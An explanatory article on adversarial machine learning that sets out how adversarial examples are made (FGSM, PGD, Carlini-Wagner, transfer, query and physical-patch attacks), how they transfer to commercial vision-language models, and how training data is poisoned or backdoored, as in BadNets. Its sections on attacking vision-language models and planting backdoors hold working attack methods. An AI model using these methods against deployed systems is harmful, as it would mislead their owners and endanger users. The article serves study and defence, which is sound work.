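# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning: Test-Time and Training-Time Attacks on Deep Neural Networks

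## What are the two attacks, and how do they differ?

Adversarial examples and data poisoning are two ways to deliberately make a machine-learning system fail. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, often with a change that people overlook. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, adding or changing some of the data the model learns from. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, a field that began with spam filters in the early 2000s. It grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition, were vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between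 2021 and July 2024.

### Training, testing and the gradient

A deep neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. An image enters as a list of pixel values and a list of scores comes out, one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, a paper on networks with hidden malicious behaviour, write the output of one layer as

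φ(W·a + b)

where a is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before. The layer multiplies them by its weights W, adds offsets b, and puts each result through a simple nonlinear function φ.

To train the network, developers collect images x with correct labels z and choose a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. The training algorithm then searches for the weights and offsets, together written Θ, that make the total loss over the training set smallest:

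Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σ L(F(x, Θ), z)

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large network, so training algorithms use the gradient to reduce the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

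The same calculus works on the input. If the weights are held fixed, the gradient with respect to each pixel measures how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. An attacker who can compute this gradient knows which pixels to change and in which direction. A poisoner needs to know how the trained network would differ if one training example were different. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, points out that this takes far more computation, because each change to the example requires training the classifier again.

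After training, developers normally freeze the network's weights and measure its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on images it did not train on. Clean accuracy predicts performance in use only if the inputs in use come from the same source as the training data, an assumption that *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls stationarity. Adversarial examples break this assumption by changing the inputs the network receives after training, while data poisoning breaks it by changing the training data.

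Most experiments on these attacks use a few public image collections. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The most widely used version of ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000 classes according to Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page, and 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images according to ImageNet's own site. Older work often uses MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers usually report poisoning results as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so the number of images this represents depends on the size of the dataset. One per cent means 500 images in CIFAR-10 and nearly 13,000 in ImageNet.

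### One stop sign, attacked twice

Suppose a company trains a network to read traffic signs from a car's camera.

In a test-time attack, which security researchers also call evasion, the attacker changes the input to a trained network without changing its weights. For example, an attacker could put a specially designed sticker on a stop sign so that a passing car's network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The same network would still correctly classify the unaltered stop sign across the road.

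Suppose instead that the company takes some of its training pictures from a website where anyone can upload. The attacker uploads several hundred photographs of stop signs labeled "speed limit". The company downloads them with everything else, trains the network and installs it. Months later, cars begin to misread stop signs that have no sticker on them.

| | Sticker on a real sign (test-time attack) | Mislabelled pictures in the training set (data poisoning) |
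|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | The sign, or its image on the way to the network | Some of the training data, but no car and no sign |
| When the harm appears | As soon as a car passes | After the next training run, perhaps months later |
| How many inputs it affects | The altered sign, or more if the attacker reuses the sticker | Anything from one chosen sign to signs of every kind |
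| Whether the damage lasts | Until someone removes the sticker, though the network stays just as vulnerable | For as long as the poisoned network stays in use |
| Who could notice | A passer-by, the driver, or software that screens inputs | Whoever checks the training pictures or tests the finished network |
| How the owner repairs it | Reject the input, or clean the sign | Find the bad pictures, remove them and retrain |

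The number of signs a poisoned network misreads depends on the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the network worse in general, until it is useless. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the network misread a few chosen inputs, such as the stop sign outside one particular building, without altering those inputs. Poisoning that causes more errors is easier to catch. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack, by Shen and colleagues, on a system in which many users train a model together. Poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A routine check on held-out data would expose so large a failure, and Gu and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy such a model. Targeted poisoning that affects a single sign barely changes the model's average accuracy.

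Checking the labels would catch the attacker in the example, since a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because every poisoned picture has a label that a human checker would accept. The harm comes from subtler changes to the picture itself.

Once the company has removed every bad picture and retrained from scratch, the poisoner's work is gone, but rejecting the stickered sign deals with only that sticker. The network's underlying weakness can exist without anyone having planted it, and ordinary retraining doesn't seem to remove it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained separate networks on two halves of MNIST with no pictures in common. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another,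 an effect researchers call transfer.

Poisoning can also reach a system already in use if its owner keeps retraining it on data from the field. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes such systems as natural targets, especially when no person labels the new data. In the example, a car might photograph the stickered sign, label the photo with the network's wrong answer, and send it to the company, where it would become a poisoned training example.

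### Backdoors need both kinds of access

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, so it fits neither column of the table. Suppose the attacker adds a small yellow square to the stop sign in each poisoned photograph before labelling it "speed limit". The network can fit all its training data by learning to classify stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow square, in which case it classifies them as speed limit signs. The error appears only when the attacker sticks a yellow square, called the trigger, on a real stop sign.

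Gu and colleagues built a sign classifier of this kind, with a yellow Post-it note as one of the triggers, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. In their formulation, a backdoored network must meet two conditions. It must reach the accuracy the customer requires on a private validation set, and it must give a different answer from an honestly trained network on any input with the trigger. These conditions hardly conflict, because the customer's validation images do not contain the trigger, so even a large test on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor.

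Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. But the attacker may control more than the training data. In the BadNets experiments, the attacker was a contractor who ran the whole training process, and Vassilev and colleagues note that someone who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

A backdoor and an adversarial sticker could look the same on the road, since in both cases a car fails to stop at a sign with something stuck to it. An adversarial sticker has to carry a pattern that a network misreads even though it has not been tampered with, while an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger freely and can make it inconspicuous. Removing the sticker stops the error in both cases, but after a backdoor attack the company still has a corrupted network to replace. Gu and colleagues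 predicted in 2017 that backdoors would outlive any cure for adversarial examples, because networks are meant to detect particular properties of an input and treat that input differently. They had no experimental result to show this, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a network robust to tiny changes in pixels could still learn that yellow squares mean speed limits.

### Threat models

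Whether an attack matters depends on who could carry it out. Security researchers therefore state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A claim that a network resists attack means little without a threat model.

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, such as the sign classifier, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They then divide attacks by stage, training or deployment. For predictive systems they list three goals:

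- **Availability breakdown:** the system becomes useless to its legitimate users.
- **Integrity violation:** the system gives the wrong output that the attacker wants, while mostly working as usual.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model.

The sticker attack, targeted poisoning and backdoors are all integrity violations. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a language model overrides its developer's instructions, is classified under generative AI as a deployment-time attack.

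They divide the attacker's capabilities into six types. The stop-sign attackers used two of them, training data control and testing data control. An attacker with model control changes the weights directly, and one with source code control changes the training program or a library it relies on. Query access only lets the attacker send inputs and read the predictions. The last type, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker supplies the examples but somebody else labels them, as in clean-label poisoning. This is common in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database and antivirus software assigns the label.

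A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because they want to know how a system fares in the worst case, and because a defence that works only while it stays secret is fragile. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat, also belong in the white-box category. Biggio and Roli think it goes too far to say that black-box attackers have "zero knowledge". Someone attacking a network that recognises animals knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures to train a substitute network.

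The attacker's capability also has to be quantified. For test-time attacks on images, the measure is usually the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance measure. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign, and the network would be right to read it as one. For poisoning, the comparable measure is the poisoning rate. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the attack gets stronger instead of reporting it at a single attack strength, since a classifier that is more accurate on clean inputs can be less accurate under attack. Robust accuracy is the accuracy when an attacker may alter every input within the budget.

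The word "targeted" has two meanings in the literature. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify particular inputs. In work on adversarial examples, "targeted" usually means the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, rather than any wrong answer.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Attackers were evading learned classifiers well before deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word in the message and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer misspells the words that count most against the message and adds words that are common in legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli regard these altered messages as the first adversarial examples against linear filters.

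Poisoning attacks followed within a few years. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known one, in 2006, fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with spam full of ordinary words, which made it block legitimate mail.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified both kinds of attack in one scheme, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They called attacks that alter training "causative" and those that do not "exploratory". They also separated targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones, and attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Much of the NIST taxonomy still follows these distinctions. Barreno and colleagues also warned that an attacker could gradually shift a system that never stops learning, and that the drift may be hard to detect.

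Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how much harm a single poisoned example can do. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, on 100 MNIST digits to tell one digit from another, such as 7 from 1. They then added one extra picture that their algorithm had adjusted step by step to do the most damage. In the runs they present, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above what a single randomly mislabelled digit caused. The training set was tiny, and the attacker knew all of it, which they concede is generally unrealistic. They defend the basic scenario because attackers can rarely get into an existing training database but can often contribute new data to it.

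Nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks proved easy to evade at test time, although some researchers had hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer than linear ones. Early in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. But that strategy turned out to suit linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2017), which they co-wrote, instead used the classifier's gradient to decide what to change. It was first presented later in 2013 and posted online in 2017. The attack also worked when the attacker had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on similar data.

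Szegedy and colleagues came across the same phenomenon in December 2013 while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's prediction. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. They found such changes for every image they tried, in every network they studied. On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

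Papers on deep learning, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), commonly date the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception because of the earlier work on spam filters in 2004, and they are right about evasion in general. But Szegedy and colleagues also showed that a network's answer could be changed by alterations that a person looking at the picture would probably miss, whereas a spammer's edits are visible to anyone who reads the message.

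## How is an adversarial example made?

An attacker makes an adversarial example by adjusting the image, with the network's weights fixed, until the loss is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

maximise L(F(x + δ, Θ), z) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, z its correct label, Θ the network's weights, and δ a list of changes, one for each pixel value. The budget ε caps the size of δ. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises the loss against t instead. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that such attacks generally succeed less often than attacks that accept any wrong answer.

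### How big is a change?

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list three common ways to measure the size of δ. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.

Most budgets in the literature look like "L∞, ε = 8/255". An image file normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and developers often divide these by 255 before feeding them to the network. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

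A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead change only three of the numbers from 0 to 255. The two budgets allow quite different images, so a robustness figure for one distance doesn't apply to another.

Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large L∞ distance, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

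### Why tiny changes add up

A linear example shows how a 3% change can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph scores 0.5.

With ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight and raises every one that has a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But all of them push in the same direction:

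3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.46, and the classifier no longer answers "stop sign".

Now suppose the attacker picks each direction by tossing a coin. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net effect grows with the square root of the number of pixel values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The score stays close to 0.5. Random noise alters every pixel value by exactly as much as the attack does, but it would have to shift the score almost 29 times as far as it typically does to change the answer.

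Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In general, if the n weights have average size m, the attacker can move the score by ε·m·n. If the weights are equal in size, the chosen change moves the score √n times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. The difference would explain why handwritten digits in experiments by Szegedy and colleagues withstood heavy noise but were misclassified after much smaller adversarial changes.

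Goodfellow and colleagues also tried it on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can easily read the altered ones. Researchers dispute whether linearity also explains the weakness of deep networks, but the idea led to an attack on them that takes very little computation.

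### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't linear, but over a small enough region its loss behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights of that linear approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the trick from the linear example to those weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient, moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction, and clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. Discarding the size of the gradient makes sense under an L∞ budget because the budget limits each pixel value separately.

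The best-known picture in the field comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern of signs by itself "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the attack had not simply added a faint image of a gibbon to the photograph.

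The panda was a laboratory demonstration. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) observes that the change is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit PNG file. But the method also worked with larger changes. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

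FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single step. If the loss curves along the way, that step can fail to produce an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner tested FGSM on Inception v3, a stronger ImageNet network, using a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. FGSM reached the target class for 2% of images. They searched over ε for each image and counted a failure only when no value worked, so a bigger budget would not have helped. Repeating the step many times, with a new gradient each time, succeeded for 99% of images.

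Mądry and colleagues call the repeated version projected gradient descent (PGD), and it remains the standard attack for anyone who has the model's weights. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the image back within the budget. In their CIFAR-10 experiments the budget was 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the attack took 7 steps of size 2:

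1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding random noise of at most 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than 8 away from the original, set it back to exactly 8 away.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Because the attacker recomputes the gradient each time, a pixel value that started off in a bad direction can turn round.

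PGD is not guaranteed to find the image with the highest loss within the budget. To see how far it might fall short, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

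A network can appear much safer under one attack than under another. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. For this reason, many benchmarks now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

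### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner

With PGD, the attacker fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image within it. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. They fix the wrong answer t and look for the smallest change that produces it. For the L2 distance they solve

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

with

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′) is the list of class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. When κ = 0, f is the gap between the highest score and t's score. Once t has the highest score, f is zero and only the distance term remains, so the search then shrinks the change to the input. With a larger κ, the search keeps increasing t's lead until it reaches κ, and the resulting adversarial examples fool other networks more often.

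Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping them to that range can leave the search stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and search over w. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the distance term has almost no effect and the change is larger than necessary. They try 20 values of c for each image, looking for the smallest that works.

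Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar formula with the ordinary training loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and ranked the training loss last. When the network is confident about an image, the loss is almost flat around it, so the search needs a very large c to move away from the image. A little further from the image, the loss becomes steep, and the same c gives distance too little weight in the search.

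On Inception v3, their L∞ version reached a randomly chosen class for every image tested, with an average change of 0.006, or about 1.5 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. FGSM rarely succeeded, and when it did, it needed a change ten times as large. Their L0 version changed 410 pixels on average, under half a per cent of the picture. Changes this small can disappear when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, so they rounded first and then, where necessary, repaired the attack by changing one pixel value at a time. Each attack took at most a few minutes per image. They had designed the method to break defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded against that defence every time.

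### Attacking a model from outside

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Someone attacking a commercial service has neither, but there are two ways to attack without them.

One method is a transfer attack, in which the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate model they have and sends the resulting image to the real target. If no suitable surrogate exists, the attacker can build one by sending pictures to the target, recording its outputs, and training a network to reproduce them.

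How well this works depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their specially trained CIFAR-10 network with images made on two other networks. Images from a separately trained copy with the same special training lowered the target's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while images from a copy with ordinary training lowered it only to 86.0%. An attacker who can't tell which surrogate resembles the target usually optimises one image against several at once, in the hope that an image that fools all of them will also fool the target.

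The attacker can also search by querying the model repeatedly. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering one pixel value and comparing the two scores. Doing this for every pixel value takes 6,144 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224-by-224 photograph. Changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern, noting whether the score for the correct answer falls, and averaging over many patterns takes far fewer queries. This gives only a rough estimate, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component.

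Some services return only a label, without a score. The attacker can then start from a picture that the service already gets wrong and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The picture ends up close to the original and just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

Query attacks don't depend on finding a good surrogate, but they cost money, take time and leave thousands of nearly identical images in the service's logs, whereas a transfer attack may need only one upload.

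### Printed and built objects

So far the attacker has controlled every number that enters the network. Someone who puts a sticker on an object doesn't. The camera may be near or far, tilted, in sun or in shade, and it adds noise of its own. Adversarial examples made by the standard methods often stop working after such changes, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out. Their solution, expectation over transformation, is to optimise for the average result over many simulated views:

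maximise the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is one random combination of angle, distance, lighting and so on, P is the probability the network gives to the wrong class y, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original in that view. At every step the attacker draws a new batch of views, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average gradient. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues rendered the views with 3D graphics software. Each pixel of a view is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern, so the gradient can be traced back from the view to the pattern. They also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of their 3D printer.

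Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make an image classifier label it a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception v3 classified 82 of the photographs as a rifle, 16 as something else and 2 as a turtle. A baseball with a pattern meant to be classified as espresso was labeled espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. The test covered only two objects, and the attackers had full access to the network. But the network classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time, so the pattern was responsible for the errors. Fooling the network from a wider range of viewpoints requires a larger change to the object's surface.

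An adversarial patch can change a small area of an image by any amount, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) optimised a patch over random training images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. VGG16, another ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the network's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. The patch also worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. Brown and colleagues suggest that a network that must give each picture one label learns to detect the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

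Anyone can print such a patch without knowing anything about machine learning. The patch behind the banana result was optimised against five networks, including VGG16, and was less effective on unfamiliar models. It worked against a phone app it was not designed for only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Later researchers applied both techniques to road signs and cars.

### Vision-language models

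A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Most have an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, which the language model then processes along with the text. The model doesn't choose its answer from a fixed list of classes, so the attacker needs a different loss. The attacker usually picks a second photograph and alters the first until its features match those of the second. If the attack works, the model describes the second photograph when given the altered one.

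Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial models in this way using five openly available surrogates. They built the attack on PGD, with 300 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 budget above. At each step they averaged the gradient over five copies of the picture, with brightness ranging from a quarter of normal to four times normal and with random shifts in colour. This is expectation over transformation again, applied to differences between image encoders instead of camera angles. They matched features of small regions as well as of the whole picture. In a smaller test on six commercial models, removing the brightness and colour changes lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing only the regional matching lowered it to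 69.2%.

The main tests used 1,000 pairs of photographs for each model. The table gives the success rate next to the best result from the earlier attacks tested for comparison.

| Commercial model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
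| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Success is defined more loosely here than in image classification. The target model captioned both the altered photograph and the photograph that the altered one was meant to resemble. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored how similar the captions were, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. This standard is still strict enough that attacks don't pass by luck, since two of the older methods had average success rates under 1% with the same scoring method.

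A more serious reservation is that Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings by trying them on six of these commercial models, so the 75.0% average for those six is probably somewhat inflated. The GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came later, in August 2026, are a fairer test because they were not among the six. The attack's average on them was 66.7%, which is still high for an attacker with no access to the model's internals.

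Commercial models are harder to attack than open ones. The same attack averaged 86.3% on six open models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difference to a larger gap between surrogate and target, and uses several surrogates and varied inputs to compensate. Newer versions are not always safer. In the table, the GPT-5.6 models resist the attack better than their predecessors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash resists it slightly less well than Gemini 3.5 Flash. A different attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

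An attack's success rate on one generation of models can be a poor guide to how well it works on the next. A 2025 paper claimed in its title that its attack, M-Attack, succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack on six models from 2026, and its success rate averaged 34.8%. They used their own surrogate models and scoring, which may account for part of the drop.

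A competition held in spring 2026 tested transfer under stricter rules. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams altered pictures of traffic scenes to make vision-language models answer questions wrongly. In the final round, half the score came from a model whose identity the organisers kept secret. Teams could submit only twice a day, so they could not search for an attack through repeated queries. Success against the known model was a weak predictor of final rank. The team that won the first round came fifth, and the team that had placed eighteenth came second.

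Several of the leading teams used PGD with the refinements described above. But the winners relied on blurring parts of the pictures and scattering written characters across them, and another top-five team wrote short phrases into every camera view. Vision-language models can read text in a picture, so an attacker can sometimes mislead one with words, without computing a gradient.

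## How is a training set poisoned?

To make an adversarial example, an attacker adjusts an input to a network whose weights are already fixed. A poisoner has to choose data before the weights exist, and can influence them only through a training run that somebody else carries out. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write targeted poisoning as two problems, one inside the other. For a single target picture it looks like this:

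choose Δ to minimise L(F(x̂, Θ(Δ)), t)

where Θ(Δ) = arg min over Θ of Σ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, Θ), zᵢ)

The lower line is ordinary training, except that the attacker has secretly added small changes Δᵢ to some of the pictures xᵢ. In the upper line, the attacker picks those changes so that the trained network gives the wrong answer t for the unaltered target picture x̂. An attacker who adds new examples or changes labels faces the same two-level problem, but chooses those examples or labels instead of Δᵢ.

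The poisoner's problem is hard to solve because Θ depends on Δ. A PGD attacker gets a gradient by working backwards through the network once. To find how one pixel in a training picture affects the target, a poisoner would have to work backwards through the whole training run, because the pixel alters the first step that uses the picture and therefore every later step. An ImageNet run can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Geiping and colleagues call the direct calculation intractable for deep networks, though it is feasible for simpler models such as support vector machines. An earlier attack called MetaPoison looked only two training steps ahead, and by their count it still took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. The poison also has to work without the poisoner knowing the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the pictures will be used.

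### Moving a boundary

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and assigns it to the class with the nearer average. The training set has 100 points from the first class at 0 and 100 from the second at 10, so the boundary lies at 5. The attacker wants the classifier to assign a particular point at 6 to the first class, but can't change that point.

The attacker adds 20 points at 20 and labels them "first class". The average of the first class becomes

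(100 × 0 + 20 × 20) / 120 ≈ 3.3

and the boundary moves to (3.3 + 10) / 2 ≈ 6.7. The target at 6 is now on the first-class side. Points near 0 and 10 are still classified correctly, so a test on typical data would show no loss of accuracy. The owner could still notice something by checking the training set, because the classifier puts the 20 poisoned points in the second class, contrary to their labels. A deep network often has enough weights to fit its poisoned examples as well, which removes this clue.

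Twelve points at 20 would have been enough to flip the target, and so would a single point at 203. Extreme points move the average further, but they are also easier to spot. Clean data dilutes the poison, so success against this classifier depends on the attacker's share of the data. With 10,000 clean points in each class instead of 100, the attacker would need 1,112 points at 20 instead of 12.

### Why a backdoor can need so few examples

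A backdoor can escape this dilution. Suppose a sign classifier gives each picture a score, and a score above zero means "speed limit". An ordinary stop sign scores −4. Now give the classifier one more feature, r, which is 1 if there is a yellow square on the sign and 0 if there isn't, with a weight v that starts at zero:

score = usual score + v·r

The gradient of the loss with respect to v is the gradient with respect to the score, multiplied by r. In every clean picture r is 0, so clean pictures contribute nothing to the gradient for v. In the poisoned pictures, which show stop signs with yellow squares and are labeled "speed limit", r is 1 and training increases v. A stop sign without a yellow square scores −4 whatever v is, but one with a yellow square scores above zero once v passes 4.

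The poisoned pictures also push the ordinary weights towards reading all stop signs as speed limits, but the clean stop signs push those weights back. The clean pictures don't push v back, however many there are. However, many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually shrink v if poisoned pictures came up rarely enough.

Gu and colleagues came close to this idealised case in their BadNets experiments on MNIST. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked is always dark in clean images. They copied a random part of the training set, brightened the pixel in the copies, mislabelled them, and trained a network on the copies and the original data together. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label. In each case the network gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99.9% of digits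 with the trigger, and its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when the poisoned copies made up only 10% of the training data.

The yellow-square calculation doesn't match their network exactly, because theirs was convolutional. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole picture, so no weight in its first layer belongs to one corner alone. But when they inspected the trained network, some first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger.

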